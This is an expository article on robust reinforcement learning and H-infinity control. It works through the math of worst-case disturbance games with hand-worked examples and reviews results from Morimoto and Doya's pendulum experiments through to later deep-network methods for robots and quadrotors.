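# Robust reinforcement learning against worst-case disturbances, from Morimoto and Doya to learned adversaries

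## What does it mean to design a controller for the worst case?

Robust reinforcement learning trains agents for surroundings that may differ from those in which they learned. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour until the rewards stop rising. It usually does this in a simulation, where a fall does no damage. A robust method searches for the behaviour that does best under the most harmful disturbance or modelling error within some stated limit. Control engineers had worked on that problem since around 1980, calling it H-infinity (H∞) control, and in 2000 Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* applied that approach to learning agents.

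Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, trained a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg to walk in simulation. To leave some room for error, the simulator drew the robot's extra load at random from between −1 and 3 kg. When they mounted 15 kg on the real robot's torso, its body sagged, its steps lost their rhythm, and it failed in every trial. In a second simulator, the loaded robot collapsed backwards almost at once because it could not produce enough torque to hold the weight up. When trained on loads of up to 20 kg, the robot shuffled on its knees, which kept it stable over the whole range of loads but was not the upright walking that the task required.

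Much smaller differences can make a controller fail. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained separate policies for a simulated one-legged hopper with a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 units, then tested each policy at other masses. Each became unstable at masses only slightly different from the one it was trained on, and the hopper fell over when it tried to move forward. They did not find this surprising, because deep networks are so good at exploiting the regularities of a simulator.

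### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of this literature models the task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the hopper, the state consists of joint angles and velocities, the actions are torques at the joints, and the reward increases with forward speed. Making the torso heavier changes p but not the set of possible states or actions.

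A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state either an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, where the discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it keeps to its policy. The return from now on is the present reward plus the discounted return from the next state, so a correct value function satisfies V(s) = E[r + βV(s′)], where E stands for the average over chance. An agent that is still learning has only estimates, and those will not fit together perfectly. The misfit on a single step is the temporal-difference error:

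δ = r + βV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the estimates are V(s) = 10 and V(s′) = 12, the reward is 1 and β = 0.9. Then δ = 1 + 10.8 − 10 = 1.8. The step went better than expected, so the estimate for s should rise.

Actor-critic methods use the error δ = r + βV(s′) − V(s) to update both the critic, which holds the value estimates, and the actor, which holds the policy. The critic moves V(s) towards r + βV(s′). The actor makes the action it just tried more likely if δ was positive and less likely if δ was negative.

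Policy-gradient methods treat the policy as a function with adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. They use sampled episodes to estimate which small change in the parameters would raise the return, then take a step in that direction. Too large a step can ruin a working policy, so trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how far each update may move the action probabilities. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) achieves much the same restraint with less computation, by removing the incentive to move the probabilities beyond a narrow range. The hopper was trained with TRPO and the two-legged robot with PPO. Both algorithms raise the expected return in the environments that the simulator supplies, and training does not penalise a policy for failing in any others.

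An opponent changes that. In a zero-sum Markov game, the form that Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used, two policies act on one environment. The agent and the adversary observe the same state and choose their actions at the same moment. The next state depends on both choices. The agent receives r and the adversary receives −r, so whatever one gains the other loses. Write R(μ, ν) for the agent's expected return when it plays policy μ against the adversary's policy ν. A saddle point is a pair (μ*, ν*) for which

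R(μ, ν*) ≤ R(μ*, ν*) ≤ R(μ*, ν) for every μ and every ν.

The left-hand inequality means that the agent cannot gain by changing its policy alone. Robustness comes from the right-hand inequality, which means that the adversary cannot push the return any lower. The agent therefore earns at least R(μ*, ν*) under any disturbance the adversary could have produced.

A saddle point may require random choices. Suppose an agent can brace left or right while an adversary pushes from either side, and the agent scores 1 if it braces on the correct side and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 0 if it commits first, because the adversary then picks the other side, and 1 if the adversary commits first, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. If each side tosses a coin, the agent scores ½ on average, and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Lloyd Shapley introduced games of this kind with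 many states. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, his work contains the first proof that the two-player zero-sum version has an equilibrium in stationary policies, which do not change over time. The control problems below are smoother than the bracing game, and neither side needs to randomize in them.

### A modelling error as a disturbance

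We can treat a robot that is heavier than its model as if it faced an opponent by rewriting the equations, even though nobody is interfering with the robot.

A simple model of a leaning body is dx/dt = x + u, where x is its angle from upright and u is the controller's correction. The x term makes the lean grow on its own, as in anything top-heavy. If the real body is more unstable and follows dx/dt = 1.5x + u, we can write its equation as dx/dt = x + u + w, with w = 0.5x. The term w then contains all of the model's error. It enters the equation like a push from outside, but it depends on the body's own state. Pinto and colleagues give the physical example of high friction at test time, which acts like extra forces at the points of contact, directed against the motion.

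Morimoto and Doya warn against relying on random noise in the simulation to prepare an agent for disturbances. A disturbance that comes from a modelling error can be strongly correlated, so the standard assumption of Gaussian noise may not hold. In the example, w always pushes the body the way it is already falling, and it grows as the body falls. Random noise pushes either way with equal probability and largely cancels out. With the weak controller u = −1.2x, the model follows dx/dt = −0.2x, so the lean dies away, and under random pushes x wanders near zero. With the same controller, the real body follows dx/dt = 0.3x and falls over.

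For linear systems with quadratic costs, independent Gaussian disturbances raise the expected cost but do not change which controller is best. The optimal feedback gain is the same at every noise level, including zero, so adding noise to the design problem does not make the controller more robust.

H∞ control makes no assumption about how w is distributed. Its standard set-up has four signals. The controller receives a measurement y and applies an input u. The disturbance w enters from outside, and the output z collects whatever the designer wants to keep small, typically both the error in the state and the effort that goes into correcting it. The energy of a signal, written ‖w‖², is the integral of its square over time. Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a review that shares its title with Morimoto and Doya's paper, define the H∞ norm of the controlled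 system as

‖T‖∞ = the largest value of ‖z‖ / ‖w‖ over all disturbances w,

which is the square root of the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy. If the norm is 2, a disturbance of energy 1 can never produce more than 4 units of output energy. For a linear system the norm is also the highest amplification at any single frequency. White noise spreads its energy over all frequencies, so a controller can do well under noise and still have one frequency at which it amplifies badly, and a modelling error may feed precisely that one. (The H refers to the Hardy space, the space of functions in which the optimisation takes place.)

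The norm matters because it can guarantee stability when the error closes a loop. Let Δ be the error, an unknown mapping from the output z to the disturbance w, like "multiply the lean by 0.5" above. The small-gain theorem guarantees that if ‖T‖∞ is at most γ, the whole loop is stable for every stable Δ whose gain is below 1/γ. On each trip around the loop, the controlled system multiplies a signal's size by at most γ and the error multiplies it by less than 1/γ, so the signal shrinks each time and dies out. This argument uses only the size of Δ, so the error may be linear or nonlinear, and the designer need not know its form.

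The number γ is the attenuation level, and a smaller γ guarantees stability under larger errors. With γ = 2 the guarantee covers errors with gain below 0.5, and with γ = 1.25 it covers errors with gain below 0.8. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so the system may well stay stable under an error with gain above 1/γ.

Robust control grew out of criticism of the state-space methods of the 1960s and 1970s, which did not explicitly account for errors in the model and often produced controllers that lacked robustness. George Zames, who had proved the small-gain theorem in 1966, J. William Helton and Allen Tannenbaum introduced the H∞ approach in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Zames's 1981 paper posed controller design as a problem of minimising sensitivity.

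### From a bound to a game

A bound on a ratio is awkward to optimise one moment at a time. Squaring it and moving everything to one side gives a more useful form. For a system that starts at rest, the requirement ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ for every disturbance is the same as

∫₀^∞ (zᵀz − γ²wᵀw) dt ≤ 0 for every w.

(The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so zᵀz is the sum of the squares of the entries of z.) If the inequality holds for the worst w it holds for all of them. So let one player choose u to make the integral small and another choose w to make it large:

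V*(x) = min over u, max over w, of ∫₀^∞ (zᵀz − γ²wᵀw) dt

This is a differential game, in effect a zero-sum Markov game in continuous time, with costs instead of the rewards used in reinforcement learning. The controller meets the bound if the adversary cannot achieve a positive payoff when the system starts at rest.

The adversary incurs a penalty of γ² for every unit of energy it uses. When γ is large, the penalty outweighs what the adversary gains from disturbing the system, and as γ grows without limit the disturbance vanishes and the problem becomes ordinary optimal control. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021) instead puts a hard limit on the size of the disturbance, which Morimoto and Doya only penalized. Another line of work defines an uncertainty set of possible environments and uses the worst of them. The adversary has to be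 restrained in some way, because with no limit or penalty it would stop the agent from learning anything.

Rufus Isaacs introduced differential games. For the connection between these games and H∞ control, Moos and colleagues cite Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard's book *H-infinity Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*. Pinto and colleagues took the idea of nature as an adversary from the same book.

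To solve the game, consider a single instant. Let the system move according to dx/dt = f(x, u, w). Then the value V* has to satisfy

0 = min over u, max over w, of [ zᵀz − γ²wᵀw + (∂V*/∂x) f(x, u, w) ]

The first two terms in the bracket are the cost accruing now, and the last is the rate at which V* changes as the state moves. V* is the total cost still to come, so when both sides play optimally, it falls at the rate cost accrues and the bracket is zero. This condition is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. When u and w enter it in separate terms, the order of the minimum and maximum doesn't affect the answer, and the solution is a saddle point.

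Without w, the equation is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation of ordinary optimal control. Its discrete-time counterpart is V(s) = E[r + βV(s′)], and the temporal-difference error measures how far an estimate is from satisfying that relation. A reinforcement learning agent can reduce the temporal-difference error of the game through experience, as it can in an ordinary task. Morimoto and Doya did this with a disturber that learns alongside the actor and the critic.

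For most nonlinear systems nobody can solve the equation analytically. Linear systems with quadratic costs reduce it to algebra. Wu, Zhu and Su (2026), in *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games*, state the general case. The dynamics are dx/dt = Ax + B₁u + B₂w, where the matrices A, B₁ and B₂ describe how the state, the control and the disturbance drive the system. The running cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²wᵀw, with Q and R weighting error against effort. The value then has the form xᵀPx, and the matrix P solves the game Riccati equation:

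AᵀP + PA + Q − PB₁R⁻¹B₁ᵀP + γ⁻²PB₂B₂ᵀP = 0

Given P, the saddle-point policies are u = −R⁻¹B₁ᵀPx for the controller and w = γ⁻²B₂ᵀPx for the adversary. The worst disturbance is therefore a fixed linear function of the state. The modelling error in the example of the leaning body had the same form, so designing against this adversary also guards against that kind of error in the model.

The game and the original H∞ problem match exactly only under certain conditions, and *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) lists linearity as one of them. For nonlinear systems, the game is a well-motivated way to design a controller, but the guarantee depends on how well the agent has solved the game.

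### One variable, worked by hand

Set every matrix in the Riccati equation to 1. The system is the leaning body again, dx/dt = x + u + w, with running cost x² + u² − γ²w² and value Px². Since the derivative of Px² is 2Px, the bracket in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation becomes

x² + u² − γ²w² + 2Px(x + u + w)

The controller minimises over u. Setting the derivative 2u + 2Px to zero gives u = −Px. The adversary maximises over w, and −2γ²w + 2Px = 0 gives w = Px/γ². With both put back into the bracket, every term contains x², and dividing it out leaves

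(1 − 1/γ²)P² − 2P − 1 = 0

Without a disturber, the 1/γ² term disappears, so the equation becomes P² − 2P − 1 = 0 and P = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. At γ = 2, the equation is 0.75P² − 2P − 1 = 0 and P ≈ 3.10. Each equation also has a negative root, which can be ruled out because the adversary could always leave w at zero, so the value of the game cannot be negative.

At γ = 2 the adversary plays w = 0.77x, which adds about three quarters to the body's tendency to fall. The controller responds by correcting every lean 28% harder than before. With u = −Px the lean follows dx/dt = −(P − 1)x + w. Slow, steady pushes do the most damage, and the system's H∞ norm is √(1 + P²)/(P − 1). The table shows the gain as γ decreases. The cost column assumes that the model is exact, nothing disturbs the system and x starts at 1. The last column gives the longest delay between measurement and correction at which the controller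 can still keep the system stable, in units of the time an uncorrected lean takes to grow by a factor of 2.72.

| Design level γ | Gain P | H∞ norm achieved | Smallest error that can destabilise | Cost on the exact model | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no disturber | 2.41 | 1.85 | 0.54 | 2.41 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 0.64 | 2.53 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 4.04 | 1.37 | 0.73 | 2.85 | 0.34 |
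| 1.1 | 12.00 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 6.59 | 0.12 |
| 1 or below | none | – | – | – | – |

The ordinary controller is designed without considering disturbances, but its feedback still gives it some robustness. Its norm is 1.85, which already meets a bound of 2. Designing for that bound (γ = 2) lowers the norm to 1.55.

The fourth column is the inverse of the third, as the small-gain theorem would suggest, and here the theorem's limit is tight. The smallest error that makes the ordinary controller fail has size 0.54. In this case the actuator delivers half the intended force and the body's tendency to fall is 21% stronger than modeled, much like the effect of a heavy load on a weak motor. The body then follows dx/dt = 1.21x + 0.5u. With the ordinary controller, u = −2.41x, the two terms cancel and a lean never goes away. The γ = 2 controller on the same body gives dx/dt = −0.34x, so the body recovers.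 When the model is right, this controller's cost is about 5% higher than the ordinary controller's.

Other errors of the same size do much less harm. If the actuator works and only the tendency to fall is wrong, the ordinary controller works until that tendency is 2.41 times what the model assumed, an error of 1.41. A designer who knew that the actuator was sound would not need to guard against the combination, but the worst-case method does so by default.

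As γ falls toward 1, the gain grows without bound. At γ = 1 the squared term vanishes from the equation and P = −½. Below 1 the roots are all negative or complex. Wu and colleagues write γ* for this lower limit on the levels at which a stabilising saddle point exists, and Morimoto and Doya likewise warn that no suitable policy exists if γ is too small.

One particular push shows why the floor is there. Let the body start upright and let w = e^(−t), a push that begins at 1 and fades. The lean at time t is then

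x(t) = e^t ∫₀^t e^(−s)(u + w) ds

The factor e^t grows without limit, so x stays bounded only if the integral tends to zero. The controller must therefore cancel the push in full, with early corrections counting for more than late ones. Since ∫₀^∞ e^(−s)w ds = ½, the matching integral of u must be −½, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality any such u has an energy of at least ½, which is the energy of w. Control effort counts as part of the output, so the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy is at least 1 for any controller. A ratio of exactly 1 would require u = −w at every instant, but a controller that works from x alone can respond only after x has moved. If the penalty per unit of disturbance energy is below 1, the adversary gains from every such push and gains more from a larger one, so the game has no finite value.

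The floor is a property of the system, and no controller design can lower it. A system that returns to equilibrium on its own has a lower floor. For dx/dt = −x + u + w, with the same costs, the same algebra gives a floor of about 0.71.

In theory, the best H∞ controller is the one designed for the lowest feasible γ, written γ*. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022) identifies this policy as the minimax controller and those at higher levels of γ as suboptimal. In the example, the best controller would need infinite gain. Designers usually fix γ in advance above γ*, as *A Novel Policy Iteration Algorithm for Nonlinear Continuous-Time H∞ Control Problem* (2024) does, and accept a suboptimal controller.

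High gain causes trouble on real machines well before it becomes infinite. Lutter and colleagues trained policies against worst-case disturbances and tested them on two physical pendulums, one on a moving cart and one on a rotating arm (a Furuta pendulum), with small weights attached. The policies swung each pendulum up along nearly the same path whatever the added weight. They used stiffer feedback, which came close to switching between full force in one direction and full force in the other. This helped on the cart, because the larger forces overcame the friction that held it in place. The Furuta pendulum began to chatter once it was upright, because small delays in the control loop made the policy switch direction too late. Balancing accounted for about 90% of its control cost, compared with 10% for the version trained without an adversary.

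The last column of the table shows the same pattern. The controller designed for γ = 1.1 tolerates far larger modelling errors than the ordinary one, but less than a quarter of the delay. A delay of length τ amounts to a disturbance w = u(t − τ) − u(t). When u oscillates fast enough to reverse sign within τ, w is twice as large as u, so the error has a gain of 2 however short the delay. The small-gain guarantee covers errors with gain below 1/γ. Because γ cannot go below 1 for this system, no design can extend the guarantee to an error of gain 2.

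## What did Morimoto and Doya build, and what did their pendulum experiments show?

Morimoto and Doya started from the problem that an agent learning by trial and error, with no model of its surroundings, takes too long to learn on a real machine. Morimoto's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which Kenji Doya supervised, describes a two-jointed robot that needed up to 750 trials in simulation to learn to stand up, and then another 170 on the hardware. To shorten this process, researchers gave their agents models to practise in or to plan with during the task. But no model is perfect, and an agent that relies on a bad one can do worse than an agent with none.

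Engineers had already framed control as a game between a controller and a disturbance, and they could solve it for linear systems. For nonlinear systems, they had to approximate the solution offline, using a full model. Morimoto and Doya wanted an agent to find the solution while acting. Others had already applied min-max learning to backgammon and Othello, where both players have the same role, and to a missile chasing an aircraft, where the dynamics are linear. In the pendulum task, the controller and the disturbance have different powers and the dynamics are nonlinear.

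### A reward for withstanding a disturbance

H∞ control keeps a cost down. Morimoto and Doya replaced the cost with an arbitrary reward r(x, u) and added a term for the disturbance:

q = r(x, u) + γ²wᵀw

The agent tries to maximize the total of q, and the disturber tries to minimize it. The second term increases q whenever the disturber pushes. At γ = 2, a push of size 0.5 adds 1 to q and a push of size 1 adds 4. A push therefore helps the disturber only if it lowers the agent's total reward by more than the amount it adds.

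The value of a state is the discounted total of q from then on. In continuous time the discount takes the form of a fading weight:

V(x(t)) = ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−(s−t)/τ) q(s) ds

The time constant τ sets how far ahead the agent looks. In a simulation with short time steps of length Δt, it corresponds to a discount factor β = 1 − Δt/τ. For example, τ = 1 second and Δt = 0.02 seconds give β = 0.98.

Over one such step the agent collects qΔt and moves to a state whose value it discounts by 1 − Δt/τ. Subtracting V from both sides and dividing by Δt leaves 0 = q − V/τ + dV/dt. If both sides play as well as they can, this becomes

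(1/τ)V*(x) = max over u, min over w, of [ r(x, u) + γ²wᵀw + (∂V*/∂x) f(x, u, w) ]

which is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation with its signs reversed and a discount on the left.

The discount weakens the H∞ guarantee. Take the leaning body dx/dt = x + u + w, with r = −x² − u² and V = −Px². The equation reduces to

(1 − 1/γ²)P² − (2 − 1/τ)P − 1 = 0

With no discounting (τ infinite) and γ = 2, P is 3.10 and the controller amplifies disturbances by a factor of at most 1.55. With τ = 1, P falls to 2 and the maximum amplification, √(1 + P²)/(P − 1), rises to 2.24. This exceeds the bound of 2 that the designer intended by setting γ = 2, even though the agent has solved its game exactly. The agent corrects too gently because discounting gives little weight to the later effects of a lean. In this example, the bound holds only if τ is longer than about 1.27 times the time an uncorrected lean takes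 to grow by a factor of 2.72.

### One error teaches both sides

In continuous time, the temporal-difference error δ is q − V/τ + dV/dt. The critic learns from this error. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a decaying record of which parameters affected its recent estimates, so that each error also corrects the values of states the agent has just left.

Morimoto and Doya called their design the actor-disturber-critic. The actor and the disturber each compute an output from the state and add random noise to try something slightly different:

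u = A_u(x; vᵘ) + n_u and w = A_w(x; vʷ) + n_w

Here vᵘ and vʷ are the adjustable parameters. Both sets change according to the same δ, with opposite signs:

rate of change of vᵘ = +η_u δ n_u ∂A_u/∂vᵘ

rate of change of vʷ = −η_w δ n_w ∂A_w/∂vʷ

The constants η_u and η_w are learning rates. To illustrate the rules, consider a single step in discrete time, with γ = 2 and β = 0.9. The actor's policy outputs a torque of −2 and its noise adds 0.3, while the disturber's policy outputs a push of 0.4 and its noise adds 0.1. The reward is −1, and the push of 0.5 adds a credit of 1, so q = 0. If the value estimate falls from −10 to −12, then δ = 0 + 0.9 × (−12) + 10 = −0.8. The result was worse than expected, so the actor's policy moves away from the torque of −1.7 it tried, to slightly below −2, and the disturber's policy moves towards the push of 0.5 it tried, to slightly above 0.4.

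The example also shows a weakness, because either the actor's extra 0.3 or the disturber's extra 0.1 may have caused the worse result, and δ doesn't show which. The two noises are independent, so these errors of attribution average out over many trials, but until then each side's noise interferes with the other's learning. For the nonlinear pendulum, Morimoto dealt with this by training the actor and the disturber in turns.

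### Both policies from the slope of the value function

A second version needs no separate learning for the actor and the disturber. Suppose both inputs enter the dynamics in proportion to their size, dx/dt = f(x) + g_u(x)u + g_w(x)w, and the agent's effort costs uᵀRu. Then the bracket in the value equation is a downward parabola in u and an upward parabola in w. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

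u = ½R⁻¹g_uᵀ(∂V/∂x)ᵀ

w = −(1/2γ²)g_wᵀ(∂V/∂x)ᵀ

The agent pushes the state toward higher value, as far as its actuators allow, and the disturbance pushes it toward lower value. For the leaning body, these formulas give the same policies as the Riccati equation.

The function f does not appear in either formula, so the agent has to know how strongly its inputs act on the system but not how the system moves when left alone. It can observe the reward for the state as it goes, and Morimoto leaves the weights on effort and disturbance to the designer.

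### The linear pendulum

Morimoto and Doya first tested whether their agent could find a solution they already knew. They simulated a pendulum 1 m long with a mass of 1 kg, balanced upright, and replaced its equations with the linear approximation that holds near that position. The reward was −θ² − u² + γ²w² with γ = 2, where θ is the angle from upright.

If we ignore discounting, the Riccati equation for this problem gives a torque of about −26.2θ − 8.3θ̇, where θ̇ is the angular velocity. Its coefficients are about a third larger than those of the best controller without a disturber (−19.7θ − 6.3θ̇). The worst disturbance is about 6.5θ + 2.1θ̇, which has the same effect as increasing gravity by two-thirds and replacing friction with a force that speeds the pendulum up.

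When the policies were computed from the value gradient, the critic's estimate of the matrix P converged to the Riccati solution within 300 trials. With the actor-disturber-critic, the gains of both policies came close to the theoretical ones. In both cases, Morimoto and Doya started from a controller that already kept the pendulum upright, to keep the learning stable. The experiment therefore shows that the method can refine a working controller into a robust one, but not that it can find a working controller in the first place.

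### The swing-up

In the second task, the pendulum started away from the top, and the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up speed, then catch it upright. The reward was cos θ − 1 − 0.04u² + γ²w². When the agent's input u and the disturbance w are both zero, this is 0 at the top and −2 at the bottom. The robust agent trained with γ = 0.22. Morimoto and Doya compared it with an ordinary agent that used the same kind of learning without a disturbance. Both trained on a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01, and both learned to swing it up and hold it, though the ordinary agent needed fewer swings.

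Morimoto and Doya then raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3. A given torque now accelerated the pendulum only a third as much, and friction was thirty times stronger. The robust agent still got the pendulum up, but the ordinary agent failed.

The two values of γ, 2.0 and 0.22, are closer than they look because the two tasks penalize effort differently. In the linear task, the penalty on squared torque was four times as large for the disturber as for the agent. In the swing-up task, it was only 1.21 times as large (0.0484 against 0.04). Near the top, where the linear theory applies, the game has no solution once γ falls to 0.2, where the two penalties are equal. The 3 kg result therefore comes from a game in which the disturber was close to the strongest that the theory permits.

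Morimoto also measured how γ affects the result. Each agent in the table learned on the 1 kg pendulum and was then tested on heavier ones.

| γ | Disturber's price relative to the agent's | Heaviest pendulum it could swing up and hold |
|---|---|---|
| no disturber | – | 1.70 kg |
| 0.60 | 9.0 | 1.76 kg |
| 0.55 | 7.6 | 1.88 kg |
| 0.50 | 6.3 | 2.00 kg |
| 0.45 | 5.1 | 2.18 kg |
| 0.40 | 4.0 | 2.50 kg |

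This is better evidence than a single comparison at 3 kg, because the benefit grows steadily as γ falls, which H∞ theory predicts. The ordinary agent could already handle 70% more weight than it had trained with, and training with a mild disturber raised that limit by only 60 grams.

All these swing-up results come from the value-gradient version, in which the agent also learned how strongly its inputs affected the pendulum. The actor-disturber-critic, which doesn't need to know this, was tested in the thesis on an easier task, with a mass of 1.3 kg and friction of 0.2. It succeeded, while an ordinary actor-critic failed. The disturbance learned by the actor-disturber-critic was nearly a mirror image of the control, at about a third of the size.

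### How far this evidence goes

Morimoto and Doya show one swing-up per controller in the original setting and one in the changed setting. They don't report how much the outcome varied between training runs, and they don't prove that learning converges, even for the linear pendulum. They also don't test an ordinary agent trained with random pushes or with pendulums of various weights. That comparison would have helped to isolate the cause, because such an agent might also have handled 3 kg.

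Morimoto's thesis also applies the actor-disturber-critic to a harder task, making a robot stand up, with less favorable results. The actor could apply a torque of up to 24 N·m and the disturber up to 10 N·m. In the training setting, the ordinary agent stood up in 27 of 100 trials and the robust agent in 17. When the friction coefficient at the hip rose from 0.5 to 3.0, the ordinary agent succeeded in 11 and the robust agent again in 17. If the trials were independent, the ordinary agent's fall from 27 to 11 is too large to attribute to chance, but the robust agent's lead of 17 to 11 is small enough that chance could explain it. Robust training made performance on this robot steadier but considerably worse in the original setting, and whether it improved performance in the changed setting remains uncertain.

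In 2005 Morimoto and Doya published a longer version in the journal *Neural Computation*. It adds a third system, a cart with a hinged pole that the agent must swing up by moving the cart. They report that the method learned a robust policy there too. This partly answers the objection about the narrow range of tasks, although a cart-pole is still a pendulum with four state variables.

### Planning a walk against the worst disturbance

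A critic that covers the whole state space becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, and a simple walking robot has ten. In *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* (2002), Morimoto and Atkeson avoided this problem by working only along a single motion.

Ordinary differential dynamic programming starts from a guess at the whole motion, such as the torques for one walking step. It then works backwards from the end of the step, and at each moment it fits a quadratic approximation of the remaining cost as a function of small changes in the state and the torque. The minimum of that quadratic gives a better torque. The method then runs the motion forward with the new torques and repeats the procedure. The minimax version adds a disturbance w to the quadratic and penalizes it by wᵀGw, where the matrix G plays the role of γ². At each moment it solves for the best change in torque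 and the worst change in disturbance together.

A single step shows the effect. Let the next state be x + u + w with x = 1, and let the cost be u² plus the square of the next state. Without a disturbance, the best correction is u = −0.5. Now add a disturbance at a price of 4, so that the two sides contest

u² + (1 + u + w)² − 4w²

Setting both derivatives to zero gives w = 1/7 and u = −4/7. The plan now includes a push of 0.14 in the harmful direction and a correction of 0.57 instead of 0.5. If the weight on the disturbance penalty were below 1, the problem would have no solution, just as when γ is too small.

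The method produces a planned motion and a feedback rule, u = u_plan + K(x − x_plan), that corrects deviations from the plan. Morimoto and Atkeson tried it on a simulated five-link biped that was 0.4 m tall and weighed 2 kg, with torques at four joints and disturbances at those joints and the ankle. They used a hand-tuned controller for the first guess. They then added friction that was missing from the planner's model, at a mild level and at three times that level. Torque costs in the table are in hundredths of (N·m)².

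| Controller | Torque cost, exact model | Torque cost, mild friction | Steps completed, strong friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 7.50 | 8.97 | 49 |
| Ordinary dynamic programming | 3.54 | 5.23 | 24 |
| Minimax dynamic programming | 3.86 | 5.87 | over 1,000 |

The ordinary optimiser halved the torque cost but produced the most fragile walk, which failed sooner than the hand-tuned one it started from. It had exploited details of the model that no longer held. Planning against a disturbance used 9% more torque on the exact model, and the robot was still walking when Morimoto and Atkeson stopped the trial at 1,000 steps. They had chosen the penalties for the best mix of robustness and efficiency, so the figures show the method at its best.

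They then used the robust walk to improve the model. It kept the robot on its feet long enough to collect data, from which they estimated the missing friction by regression. After they planned again with the corrected model, the torque cost under strong friction fell from 17.1 to 11.3.

The feedback rule depends on the time since the step began, and Morimoto and Atkeson left a version without that dependence for later work. A follow-up with the same main title, *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* (Morimoto, Zeglin and Atkeson, 2003), used the method to optimise the path of the swinging leg on a real biped. The long walks under unknown friction were only simulated.

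### The control engineers' version

Control engineers were also working on the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation in adaptive dynamic programming, a field that uses learned approximations of the value function to solve control problems. Part of this work predates Morimoto and Doya. In *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning for H∞ Control Design*, Luo, Wu and Huang (2014) credit Arjan van der Schaft with showing in 1992 that a sequence of simpler equations, each without an opponent, can approximate the equation.

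Early algorithms of this kind used two nested loops. They improved the disturbance until it settled, updated the controller once, and started again. Luo and Wu later updated both policies at every iteration and proved convergence by showing that the procedure is Newton's method in disguise. The leaning body makes this concrete. At γ = 2, start with a guess P, fix u = −Px and w = Px/4, and compute the cost of that pair. The result is the next guess:

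P_new = (1 + 0.75P²) / (1.5P − 2)

Starting from P = 5, the sequence is 3.59, 3.15, 3.098, 3.097, and the last value matches the Riccati solution to three decimals. P = 1 gives a controller too weak to hold the body up against the disturbance, and from there the sequence converges to the equation's negative root, which is useless. The iteration needs a good starting value here, as it did for the linear pendulum.

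Luo and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns from data recorded under any control and disturbance signals, as long as both are measured. Most earlier learning methods had to generate their data with the policies they were evaluating, including the disturbance policy. This is impractical in a real system, where a disturbance such as wind can't be made to follow a formula. For each pair of policies it evaluates, the algorithm uses least squares to fit the value function to the recorded changes in state. Like the value-gradient method of 2000, it doesn't need to know f but does need to know how the inputs affect the state.

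Luo and colleagues proved that their method converges, which Morimoto and Doya had not done for theirs. On a linear model of an F-16 aircraft with three state variables and gusts as the disturbance, the estimate reached the exact solution from 100 samples in five iterations at γ = 5. On a nonlinear benchmark with four state variables, a mass on a spring with a rotating weight, the method converged in three iterations at γ = 6. Under one test disturbance, the measured ratio of output to disturbance settled at 3.70. This is consistent with the bound of 6 but does not confirm it, because the bound concerns the worst disturbance and they had picked this one themselves.

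Kinjo, Uchibe and Doya (2018) avoided the difficult equation in another way, by using linearly solvable Markov games, a restricted class in which a change of variables makes the value equation linear. When the model differed from the test environment, controllers from these games still performed well, while the performance of those from the version without an opponent deteriorated drastically. The parameter that sets the degree of robustness still needed tuning in the continuous task.

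### Deep networks and a quadrotor

Taeho Lee and Donghwan Lee applied deep networks to the H∞ game in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*. One network controls a simulated quadrotor as it follows a path, and another produces the disturbance. A critic estimates the total cost from the state, the action and the disturbance. The controller uses the critic's gradient to lower the estimated cost, and the adversary uses it to raise the cost. This resembles the value-gradient policy of 2000, but the critic learns the effects of the action and the disturbance, so the method doesn't need g_u or g_w to be supplied. The implementation uses stabilising techniques from TD3, an algorithm that trains two critics to avoid overconfident estimates, and adapts the attenuation level γ during training.

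In their next paper, *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) described methods of this kind as effective but delicate to tune, and removed γ altogether. They had the adversary maximise the total cost divided by the total squared disturbance, so that it couldn't win simply by applying larger disturbances, which also raise the denominator. This ratio imitates the square of the H∞ norm, but the norm applies to a system that starts at rest, where zero disturbance means zero cost. A robot arm that starts away from its target incurs a cost even if nothing disturbs it, and so does the leaning body if it starts at x = 1. With the ordinary controller, the body's cost without any disturbance is 2.41, so a total squared disturbance of 0.01 gives a ratio of about 240 or more, and one of 0.0001 gives over 24,000. The adversary can therefore raise the ratio by applying almost no disturbance. The exploration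 noise that Lee and Lee add to both policies keeps some disturbance in the training data, but part of the stability they report may come from training against weak disturbances.

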